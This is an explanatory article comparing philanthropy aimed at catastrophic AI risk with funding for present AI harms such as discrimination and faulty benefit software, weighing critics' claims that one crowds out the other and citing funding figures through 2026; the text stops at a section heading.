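# The critique that existential-risk philanthropy crowds out funding for present AI harms

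## The two groups of funders

Private donors pay for much of the independent research and advocacy on the dangers of artificial intelligence, but they disagree about which dangers deserve the money. Catastrophic-risk funders give to reduce extreme risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. Public-interest AI funders are foundations that support work on how AI affects people's rights, jobs, communities and democratic institutions. Some AI ethics scholars and civil-society groups argue that funding work on catastrophic risks draws money, attention, skilled people and lawmakers' time away from harms that AI already causes. Others reply that the two causes rely on different donors, and that worrying about one does not make people worry less about the other. The dispute depends largely on who the donors are, where their interest in AI came from and how they choose their grants.

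### The two causes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow could count, even if it killed nobody. AI safety here means the research and policy field concerned mainly with severe risks from advanced AI. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff list the dangers its members focus on, including AI-enabled biological weapons, cyberwarfare, the manipulation of people and "rogue" systems. Campos founded the safety organisation SaferAI, so the chapter is partly an insider's account, though a fairly critical one. The field's technical researchers study what goes on inside AI models and try to make systems pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as alignment. Its policy specialists press for independent audits, export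 controls and other regulation.

The training programme MATS is a good example of what the money buys. In 2019 it was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the grantmaker gave the project $250,000 that year, and the programme ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS pairs each participant with an experienced mentor who teaches safety research skills. The grant therefore reduced risk only indirectly, if at all, by training people who might later find ways to reduce it.

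Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, exploitative labour conditions, surveillance and fraud. AI ethics here means the research and advocacy field concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and those harms. Its members come from computing, philosophy, sociology, policy and information science.

A Spanish case shows the kind of work that public-interest money supports. The Spanish government uses software called BOSCO to decide who gets a discount on electricity bills, and everyone already receiving the discount had to register again by the end of 2018 so that the software could reassess them. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article from a European free-software charity, reports that close to 1.5 million beneficiaries were approved, while an estimated 4.5 million people met the criteria. Some of that gap may be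 due to people who never applied. But BOSCO also automatically rejected a retired widow who qualified regardless of her income.

Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, went to court for the source code of BOSCO, a program used to decide who gets a benefit. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the group had already shown in 2019 that errors in the program kept eligible people from getting help. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio should have the code. In a testimonial printed in the European AI & Society Fund's *About Us*, Civio's director, David Cabo, credits a grantmaker with helping the case get that far. BOSCO appears to be ordinary decision software rather than machine learning, but AI campaigners take up such cases anyway because people refused a benefit face an unexplained automated decision either way.

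### From effective altruism to AI safety

A small circle of private donors sustained early work on the idea that AI might end humanity, before a movement had formed around it. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Its staff came to think that such a system might wipe people out, and in 2005 they turned to preventing that. At Oxford the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the worry much better known. Campos and Schiff trace the early culture to transhumanism, which takes a hopeful view of a "post-human" future, and to the "rationalists", an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking.

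Larger sums came with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. Its members compare whole causes, such as malaria, factory farming and pandemics, as well as individual charities. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, led many of them to AI. If future people matter as much as people alive today, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now living, because it would also prevent every life that would have followed. Suppose a trillion people might yet live. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives in expectation, more than most charities can hope to save. The argument's weakness is that nobody knows whether the trillion is right, and nobody can measure whether a given grant cut the risk by one in a million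 or not at all.

A donor can support the same grants without accepting longtermism, since protecting people alive today is reason enough for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, worked mostly on global health there and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. In a 2025 letter, Berger attributed his change of outlook to years of AI progress that did not slow.

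The most prominent donors in this group are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna. Together they founded Good Ventures, a foundation that formed a partnership with GiveWell, a research group that looks for cost-effective charities. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership and has been independent since June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its communications director writes in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that for most of its history the organisation had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". By 2025 it was also advising many other donors, but outsiders still associated the old name with Moskovitz and Tuna's money. The mission and the partnership with Good Ventures did not change, so sources that discuss Open Philanthropy are describing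 the same organisation.

Coefficient Giving funds global health, farm animal welfare and housing as well as AI. It dates its work on AI safety from 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but Campos and Schiff date the programme from 2016 and write that it quickly became the field's main grantmaker.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing service Kazaa, is another major donor. Tallinn also co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on existential risk, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's biographical note, *Jaan Tallinn* (2023). Much of Tallinn's giving follows the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Despite its name, the fund organises the evaluation of applicants and publishes recommendations, while other bodies pay the grants.

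### From civil rights to algorithms

Public-interest AI funders came to the subject from older commitments. The Ford Foundation, which dates from 1936, has long supported work on civil rights, human rights and poverty. *Technology & Society* (2021), a summary of Ford's technology programme, argues that software perpetuates existing inequalities through discriminatory targeting of adverts for housing, jobs and credit, and through biased algorithms that send more police into communities of colour. A group of civil rights advocates and technologists that bears Ford's name wrote civil rights principles for "big data" in 2014, a year before Open Philanthropy began its work on AI safety. Neither field grew out of the other. Ford credits the group with helping to bring about Google's ban on targeted adverts for predatory payday loans, and city and state bans on facial recognition. Ford is assessing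 its own grantees here, and other campaigners surely contributed to those results.

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder best known for its "genius" fellowships, runs a programme that mainly aims to hold AI systems to account. Its *Technology in the Public Interest* lists research on how to evaluate and audit AI, work on laws and their enforcement, and journalism about how AI affects people. Omidyar Network, which the founder of eBay set up with his wife, worked on economic inequality before it turned to AI, and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigned for an open internet.

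All four belong to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that Omidyar Network (2025) announced in October 2025 and co-chairs with MacArthur. The other members include arts and education funders, which suggests that AI now affects many older philanthropic causes.

The European AI & Society Fund has pooled money from 20 foundations since 2020 and passed it to organisations in 27 countries. Its stated purpose is openly political. It says that a few powerful corporations have captured the direction of AI and that the public should take it back. Besides the BOSCO case, it has helped the European Disability Forum, an association of disabled people's organisations, to employ a full-time AI policy officer. The Forum had previously relied on digital rights groups to explain how AI affected its members.

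### How each group chooses its grants

Coefficient Giving chooses causes before grants, and it scores causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives, on the theory that a dollar goes further where other donors give little. Tractability is how much more progress philanthropic money could buy. Coefficient Giving illustrates the criteria with lead poisoning. Lead contributes to around a million deaths a year, comparable to malaria or tuberculosis. Until recently it attracted $10–15 million a year from philanthropy, less than 1% of what either of those diseases received. The problem has also proved tractable. After researchers found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

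AI risk fits the method less well. A lead programme can measure its effect with blood tests, but no test can measure a fall in the probability of catastrophe. For causes like this, Coefficient Giving's staff set intermediate goals and use judgment to compare and rank grants. Campos and Schiff likewise argue that grantmakers across the sector get almost no feedback, because extinction happens once or never, and so have to rely on indirect signs of success.

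The sector's funders also try to consider what would have happened without a grant. This reasoning can leave disputes unresolved, as with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Critics within the movement say the grant helped OpenAI speed up dangerous technology. Defenders say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its attention to safety.

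Tallinn uses a panel to evaluate applicants. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, took part in the 2025 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Each recommender draws up a marginal utility function for every applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. A group that needs $200,000 for one study would score high up to that sum and low beyond it. The recommenders debate and revise their functions. Tallinn draws up similar functions for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more of the money. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the decision among them, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The fund calls its approach "hits-based giving", which means backing long shots in the hope that a few great successes will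 make up for many failures. It also admits that the outcome depends on who is on the panel.

Public-interest funders usually start from a mission and ask how AI affects it. They set programme areas and look for organisations working in them. MacArthur gives priority to groups that put human rights, equity, safety, security and accountability at the centre of their work, and it does not accept unsolicited proposals. Each member of Humanity AI must make grants in at least one of five areas. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* lists these as democracy, education, the protection of artists, work and personal security.

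These funders also care who does the work. In the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the coalition justifies an open call for applicants by saying that the communities closest to AI's impact often see most clearly what a fairer future requires. This is partly a claim about knowledge, since people who live under a system notice failures its designers miss, and partly about who is entitled to decide. The coalition's early grants follow the same thinking. One went to the Distributed AI Research Institute, to connect researchers who work from within communities, and another to a project that will hold public meetings in libraries about how people can influence the AI around them.

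Each side finds fault with the other's method. Coefficient Giving complains that most donors choose causes by personal passion or experience and so miss better ones, a description that roughly fits mission-led giving. Critics of AI safety see a "near-monoculture" in which people with similar training and assumptions decide what counts as important. The methods also involve different decisions in practice. A research-led funder is supposed to consider whether its next dollar would do more good against discrimination or extinction, whereas a foundation with a civil rights mission chose its cause years ago.

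### Where the labels overlap

The labels are rough. Campos and Schiff warn that their own account of two communities oversimplifies and misdescribes many of the people in them. Members of both worry about privacy, deception, misinformation and job losses, and want independent auditing of AI systems. MacArthur's programme covers national security as well as equity. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals, described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), includes the question of how poorer countries should adapt when AI disrupts their labour markets, which a labour foundation might equally have asked.

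Tallinn's recommenders provide a more direct test of the extent of the overlap. Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has run a separate Fairness Track with its own panel. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* presents fairness as both valuable in itself and a step towards reducing future risks to humanity. In the first round, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the fairness panel recommended $326,000 for an AI governance laboratory at Brown University and $5,000 for Foxglove, a British legal group that challenges technology companies and governments in court. A year later it recommended $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell. The main panel assessed the same pool of applicants and recommended nothing for any of the three. A catastrophic-risk donor does therefore pay for work that most people would call AI ethics, but in these cases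 it took a panel chosen for its interest in fairness to recommend it.

Individual researchers can work on both present harms and existential risk more easily than funders can budget for both. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who sat on the fairness panel in 2025, has published on algorithmic fairness and existential risk, and sees no need to choose between them.

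## The argument that one cause crowds out the other

Kasirzadeh declines to choose between the two causes, but other AI ethics scholars think wealthy donors have already chosen, and chosen badly. These critics all suspect that worry about AI catastrophe takes something away from work on present harms. They differ over what is lost and how, and some barely mention philanthropy.

### What the critics think is lost

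Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a public dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, argued in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that "research priorities follow the funding." Gebru pointed to the $704 million that the AI company Anthropic raised in 2021 and to an AI safety workshop that offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. The article named seven rich backers of efforts to prevent an AI apocalypse, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had just gone bankrupt. In Gebru's account, such money helped start a race to build ever larger language models, which produce hateful text and disinformation on a huge scale. OpenAI began in 2015 with a $1 billion pledge from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others, and Gebru wrote that its language model GPT-3 prompted competitors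 to join the race.

Most of this criticism is separate from the claim about crowding out. If Gebru is right, donors who wanted to make AI safe paid for new harms, which would be worse than depriving people who study existing harms of funding. The sums also combine investments with donations. Someone who bought a stake in Anthropic was probably choosing between companies rather than between Anthropic and a civil rights group.

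Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres widened the charge in 2024. They coined the label TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies that run from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they argue that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and that the race to build artificial general intelligence diverts resources and attention from more useful research. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the introduction to the paper on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, adds that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability. DAIR received one of Humanity AI's early grants, so it has a stake in where the money goes. The tens of billions don't show how much money AI safety grants take from other work, because the list of billionaires includes both Tallinn, who pays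 for work on preventing extinction, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who dismisses the danger. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial analysis software, came closer to claiming displacement. She argued in 2023 that people who play down existing harms by calling hypothetical existential harms more important shift resources and legislative attention away from the existing ones. Her objection is to ranking the harms this way, so it would not apply to a researcher who studies extinction without belittling discrimination.

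*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how one worry could crowd out another. The essay responds to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, in which the signatories called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards and colleagues reply that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a frightening idea can absorb much of it. Policies may conflict too. Limits on the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also hamper efforts to make AI transparent and to prevent monopolies.

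Richards and colleagues add that giving priority to extinction may weaken efforts against known harms, but not the reverse. Finite attention cannot support that claim. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill, passing one on biased hiring software leaves no time for one on rogue AI, and vice versa. Their better reason is that work on today's problems, such as manipulation, also makes later catastrophes less likely. Yet they concede that some research on existential risk, such as detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, would help people now, so work on either problem can help with the other. They want that research to continue and object only to making extinction a global priority. They offer no budgets or legislative records showing that efforts against known harms have lost funding or attention.

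Bioethicists have made a similar case about attention. In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues blame technology executives and longtermists for diverting attention from biased algorithms, misinformation, the displacement of creative work and threats to privacy. Their evidence includes a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, most of whom reported immediate concerns such as entrenched bias. But the poll was about AI's effects on science, so few people would expect extinction to come up.

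Jecker and colleagues also report an admission that bears more directly on displacement. William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism, concedes that the view favours directing resources away from present concerns, such as the plight of the global poor, and towards preventing extinction. In that example, a global health charity loses money that might never have gone to an AI ethics group.

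Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) bring most of these complaints together in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and a fellowship that placed one of its fellows in a Senate office. The dollar figure comes from a 2023 online overview, so it is out of date, and the size of one budget doesn't show that another lost money. Their deeper objection, to how longtermists weigh the future against the present, doesn't depend on the size of the budgets.

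### Four separate claims

Critics often treat four claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is displacement, where support for one cause results in a loss to another. The second is misallocation, where money goes to a less deserving cause, whether or not it would otherwise have gone to the better one. The other two claims are about power. A few donors may set a field's agenda, and AI companies may use talk of extinction to deflect scrutiny.

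| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement: present-harms work has less than it would have had | Donors, researchers or legislators who switched causes and would otherwise have stayed | Donors who would otherwise have given to malaria charities, or to nobody |
| Misallocation: the money would do more good, or meet a stronger moral claim, elsewhere | A tiny probability of catastrophe, or grants that fail to lower it | A substantial probability that grants can lower |
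| Agenda-setting: a few donors decide what a field studies | Research topics that change when grants begin and change back when they end | Researchers who took up the topic before the money came, or without it |
| Cover: AI companies escape scrutiny by talking about future risks | Weaker rules or fewer investigations after such talk | Companies that play down extinction, or that face stricter rules because of it |

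Displacement and misallocation are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. If a software billionaire gives alignment research $10 million that would otherwise have bought a yacht, no present-harms group loses money, so there is no displacement. But the same sum would pay for many court cases like the one over BOSCO, and someone who thinks AI extinction is a fantasy can still say that the billionaire wasted it. If a foundation cancels its audits of hiring software to pay for defences against AI-designed pathogens, that is clearly displacement, but the foundation may still be right if the danger is large and the defences work. A defender of AI safety funding who shows that its donors would never have paid for AI ethics has therefore answered only the claim about displacement.

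Donors can set an agenda even while every budget grows. Critics can find some support for this in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, which reports that Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority after what the funder called a "shallow investigation", consisting of informal discussions with researchers and investors who had publicly raised the alarm. A few people's judgment shaped the choices of what became the field's main grantmaker. Public-interest foundations also make decisions in private, but there are more of them, so an applicant whom Ford turns down can try MacArthur.

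Some of the struggle over agendas concerns the meaning of "AI safety". In 2024 a group of organisations that included the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla wrote about the work of the US government's new AI Safety Institute. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) explains that they wanted the institute to continue to take a broad view of the term and not to let emerging concerns overshadow known harms. Because they were asking the institute to continue its approach, their request is poor evidence that known harms had already been overshadowed.

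Companies have a plausible motive for using extinction risk as cover. Loi and colleagues point out that the topic is convenient for a company because its profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. A writer in Undark magazine adds that fixing present problems takes staff and money, and that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off members of their privacy, security and ethics teams. Talk of extinction may cost companies little, but the independent audits and export controls that AI safety groups press for would cost them money now.

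Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), a group of philosophers, doubt that a company would be wise to use talk of extinction as cover for present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, they argue that a company that frightens people about extinction invites regulation, and that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down their own risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the group has a stake in the debate. Some of their evidence is also weak. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased pictures from the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm once it becomes embarrassing, but Google could still have talked about extinction in its meetings with legislators.

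People in the industry have taken the critics' side, which is better evidence against the idea that companies generally use talk of extinction as cover. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. A company with a discrimination scandal has reason to talk about extinction, but a company that wants to avoid rules on future models has just as much reason to call extinction a distraction.

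### The displacement claim, step by step

None of the critics sets out the displacement claim in full. It needs five premises:

1. Support for catastrophic-risk work has increased that work's use of some resource, such as money, attention, skilled people or lawmakers' time.
2. Present-harms work needs the same resource.
3. The supply of the resource does not grow enough to meet the extra demand.
4. Without that support, present-harms work would have received at least part of what catastrophic-risk work took.
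5. Catastrophic-risk work does not bring present-harms work enough new support to make up the loss.

It follows that present-harms work has fewer resources than it would otherwise have had. All five premises are empirical, and hardly anyone disputes the first two. Whether the third holds depends on the resource. A billionaire can give away more, and a newspaper can move reporters from other subjects, but a legislature has a fixed amount of time.

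Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen. Even a donor with a strictly fixed budget might have taken the AI safety money from malaria nets rather than from work on present AI harms. Richards and colleagues argue at length that resources are finite, but this supports the argument only up to premise 3. It shows that funding AI safety leaves less money for something else, but not that it leaves less for work on present AI harms.

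For money, premises 4 and 5 can be reduced to a displacement rate, the number of dollars present-harms work loses for each extra dollar given to catastrophic-risk work. This rate is *s* − *g*, where *s* is the part of the extra dollar that present-harms work would otherwise have received, and *g* is the new money that the dollar draws into present-harms work, perhaps by interesting other foundations in AI. If *s* is 10 cents and *g* is 3 cents, present-harms work loses 7 cents. If *g* is larger than *s*, it gains money.

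Swoboda and colleagues take apart a neighbouring claim, which they call the Distraction Argument. It concerns public discussion of existential risk and leaves budgets aside. In their reconstruction, the discussion has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
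- It leads politicians to concentrate on possible future developments.

A further premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic of the argument has to reject one of them.

They ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction, and investors could in principle fund work on present harms too. Technology executives are prominent in AI policy, but rich industries have long influenced governments. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what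 one would expect if the argument were right.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they allow that there could be some. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this useless.

Swoboda and colleagues argue well against the four effects they list, but less well against displacement. They rely partly on trends, noting that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. But a cause can grow and still lose funding to another. If the budgets of present-harms groups rose from $100 million to $150 million when they would otherwise have reached $170 million, those groups lost $20 million despite growing. Only a comparison with what would have happened otherwise can settle the matter, and the trends don't provide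 one. The four effects also omit the direct competition for time and money that Richards and colleagues describe. Swoboda and colleagues address it by remarking that attention and resources are "not always zero-sum", which is true but doesn't establish how often they are.

### Police corruption and police incompetence

Some people who worry about extinction think the distraction argument leads to conclusions that hardly anyone accepts. Newspapers have limited space and lawmakers have limited time, so by the same reasoning it would be wrong to complain about police incompetence because this distracts from police corruption. On this view, complaints about the police help one another, because a newspaper that finds readers for stories about incompetent officers will probably print more stories about corrupt ones and fewer about house prices.

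A more general version of the reply is that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. Someone who has just learned of one danger from AI is unlikely to feel calmer about the others. Experiments with news headlines support this for public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that headlines about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about AI's present harms.

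The reply works better for worry, which takes little effort, than for staff and budgets. If a police watchdog has five investigators and three of them spend the year on incompetence, only two are left for corruption, however angry the public is about both. Public anger may eventually persuade the city to pay for more investigators, but someone has to check whether it did. A foundation's annual budget is limited in the same way, and an engineer can take a job in AI safety or in auditing but not in both. Defenders of the reply generally accept that anyone with a limited pool of money for reducing harm has to choose.

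The analogy also assumes that both problems are real. To someone who thinks rogue superintelligence is a fantasy, a fairer comparison would be between police corruption and officers possessed by demons. A reformer who has to discuss demons in every interview has less time for corruption and may look foolish by association. So part of the dispute over distraction is about whether the risk exists, and neither side can settle that by pointing to how much space a newspaper has.

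Positions of influence may be scarcer than public concern. An expert panel has a fixed number of seats, and a government that appoints people known for warning about extinction may leave out people known for exposing discrimination. Critics of police corruption and police incompetence are mostly the same people, so a seat for one of them serves both causes. But the prominent voices on extinction and on present AI harms are mostly different people, and they often dislike each other. Some defenders of AI safety suspect that this rivalry is the real source of complaints about distraction. If they are right, the rivalry is also a way for one side to lose influence when the other gains it.

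The funders are in a weak position to use the police analogy themselves. Effective altruists urge people to compare causes because a dollar spent on one is not available for another. A grantmaker that ranks lead poisoning against AI risk cannot also claim that choosing between causes involves no loss. It can reply that it chose correctly, but then it has to answer the charge that it misallocated the money.

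### Scale, neglectedness and the present

The funders' argument from scale does not require certainty that disaster is coming. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) defends the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. The engineers could not prove that the launch would fail, but with lives at stake they should not have had to. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.

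The rule covers when to take a risk seriously, but not how much a donor should spend on it. A captain should post a lookout for icebergs, but that doesn't mean half the crew should be lookouts. Price accepts that time and money are limited and recommends studying near and distant AI risks together. The argument therefore refutes critics who want to ignore extinction, but not those who think it receives too large a share of funding.

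Loi and colleagues object to the calculation itself, in which the number of possible future people outweighs any harm to people alive today. They also complain that the inputs are guesses. Unlike a coin's chance of landing heads, which can be measured, estimates of when human-level AI will arrive rely on expert opinion about something that has never happened. They further object that the method leaves out rights, which are supposed to hold even when violating them would produce a larger total benefit. They conclude that long-term and short-term work could inform each other in theory, but that longtermism is "designed to override" present claims.

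Other critics make the same complaint about the arithmetic. Richards and colleagues compare the arithmetic with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs every earthly concern. *A Sleight of Hand* (2024), a commentary on the article by Jecker and colleagues, treats it as a trick that lets abstract benefits to infinitely many people outweigh concrete harms to living people. Jecker and colleagues also reject the assumption that future people have a claim on the present. They argue that if AI wiped out humanity, the people who never came to exist would not have been wronged.

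These objections weaken arguments that rely on enormous future populations more than they weaken arguments about people alive today. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Price also argues that current estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny, which separates AI risk from philosophical puzzles about minute probabilities and vast stakes.

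The next difficulty is estimating what a grant achieves. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. Among eight billion people, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation at $1,250 each, which would be very cheap. If the same work lowers the chance by one in a hundred million, it saves 80 lives at $12.5 million each. Both figures rest on guesses, and a donor who puts either in a spreadsheet makes it look like a finding. Loi and colleagues are right about false precision, at least here. But this uncertainty does not show that the true benefit is low.

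The probability of extinction by rogue AI is also in dispute. In 2023 Richards and colleagues called it very low, partly because AI models were easily fooled, and partly because an AI would depend on people for power, chips and repairs until machines could run the whole economy. AI systems have become far more capable since then, which weakens the first reason. They still depend on human labour, but that could change, so the dependence is worth monitoring and does not guarantee safety.

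The argument from rights is also incomplete, because it may not apply to private donors. A widow whom a government program wrongly refuses a discount has a claim against the government, and that claim does not shrink because a trillion people might live in the future. It is less clear that she has a claim on Moskovitz's money. Rights mainly limit what states and companies may do to people, and a private donor who pays for alignment research has not violated hers. A critic can reply that large fortunes carry public duties, or that such donors should not hold so much power over public priorities. These are serious arguments, but they concern how donors come to have the money as well as which grants they make.

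Whether longtermism overrides everything else depends on the version. Loi and colleagues define it as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. MacAskill, as Jecker and colleagues quote him, calls the long-term future only "a key moral priority", which leaves room for others. Coefficient Giving's budget fits the weaker version better, since AI is only one of its causes. A funder that put extinction risk above every other concern would have closed its other programmes. But Coefficient Giving's spending on other causes, such as chicken welfare, may not reassure an AI ethics group.

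Loi and colleagues also offer an argument that a longtermist could accept. Human rights violations might erode democracy, weakened democracies might fail to cooperate, and a world that cannot cooperate might be unable to deal with existential threats. They suspect that longtermists neglect such paths because long causal chains are hard to model, and they admit that this suspicion needs research. Tallinn's Fairness Track already rests on a similar idea. If the argument is right, some work on present harms deserves catastrophic-risk money by the funders' own criteria, without appealing to rights.

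Funders also argue that AI risk is neglected. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* reports that when Open Philanthropy took up AI risk, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky concluded that no field, academic or otherwise, could be considered the home of the relevant expertise. A funder looking for neglected problems could see that gap as an opportunity, while a sceptic could see it as a sign that there was nothing solid to study. Both readings were reasonable at the time, and growth in the number of researchers cannot settle which was right, because money attracts researchers to poor subjects as well as good ones.

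Each new donor to AI safety also makes the cause less neglected, so the next dollar is less valuable by this criterion, and catastrophic-risk funding has grown several-fold since 2024. A funder that relied on the neglectedness argument ten years ago has to make it again with current figures and apply it to both causes. If present-harms work turns out to have much less money, that counts in its favour by the funders' own criterion.

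## How much money each side receives

Arguments about displacement often rely on funding figures from 2023, but the sums are much larger now. Five of the main catastrophic-risk funders expect to commit or raise a combined $1.5 billion or so in 2026. The largest coalition of public-interest AI funders has promised an average of $100 million a year, a ratio of roughly 15 to 1. Defining either pool more strictly or loosely changes the ratio considerably. Catastrophic-risk work remains well ahead under all the plausible definitions, but that gap alone doesn't show that it displaces funding for present harms.

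### Catastrophic-risk funders

Coefficient Giving accounts for about two-thirds of this money. Its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Commitments for 2026 are on track to pass $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone.

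A few very large grants explain part of the rise. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. According to the post, the funding is urgent because extremely powerful AI may arrive within a few years. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

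The best available figure for AI safety funding in 2023 is $46 million, from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that added up grants in public databases. This is probably too low, because the same method gave $63.6 million for 2024, well under half of what Coefficient Giving now reports for that year.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gathers figures for the other funders. Manifund, which runs a platform where donors support AI safety projects, warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises Tallinn's giving, reports totals of $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Most of the money goes to reducing existential risk from AI. The increase in 2026 came almost entirely from Moskovitz, who joined the fund's main round as a second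 donor and gave $29 million. Tallinn's share was $34.1 million, about the same as the fund's recommendations for all of 2025.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. It gave a target of $200 million for 2026 on a hiring page that it has since taken down. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $354 million for the year by doubling the rise in Longview's running total during the first half, from $89 million to $266 million. That estimate is about $150 million above the target.

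Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, though that ceiling also covers animal welfare and democracy. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, mainly for AI safety work in Europe and Asia. It raised and spent over $30 million in its first 18 months and planned to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026. "Mobilize" seems to mean raise, because Astralis's goal of granting $100 million is for 2027.

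### Money counted twice and money left out

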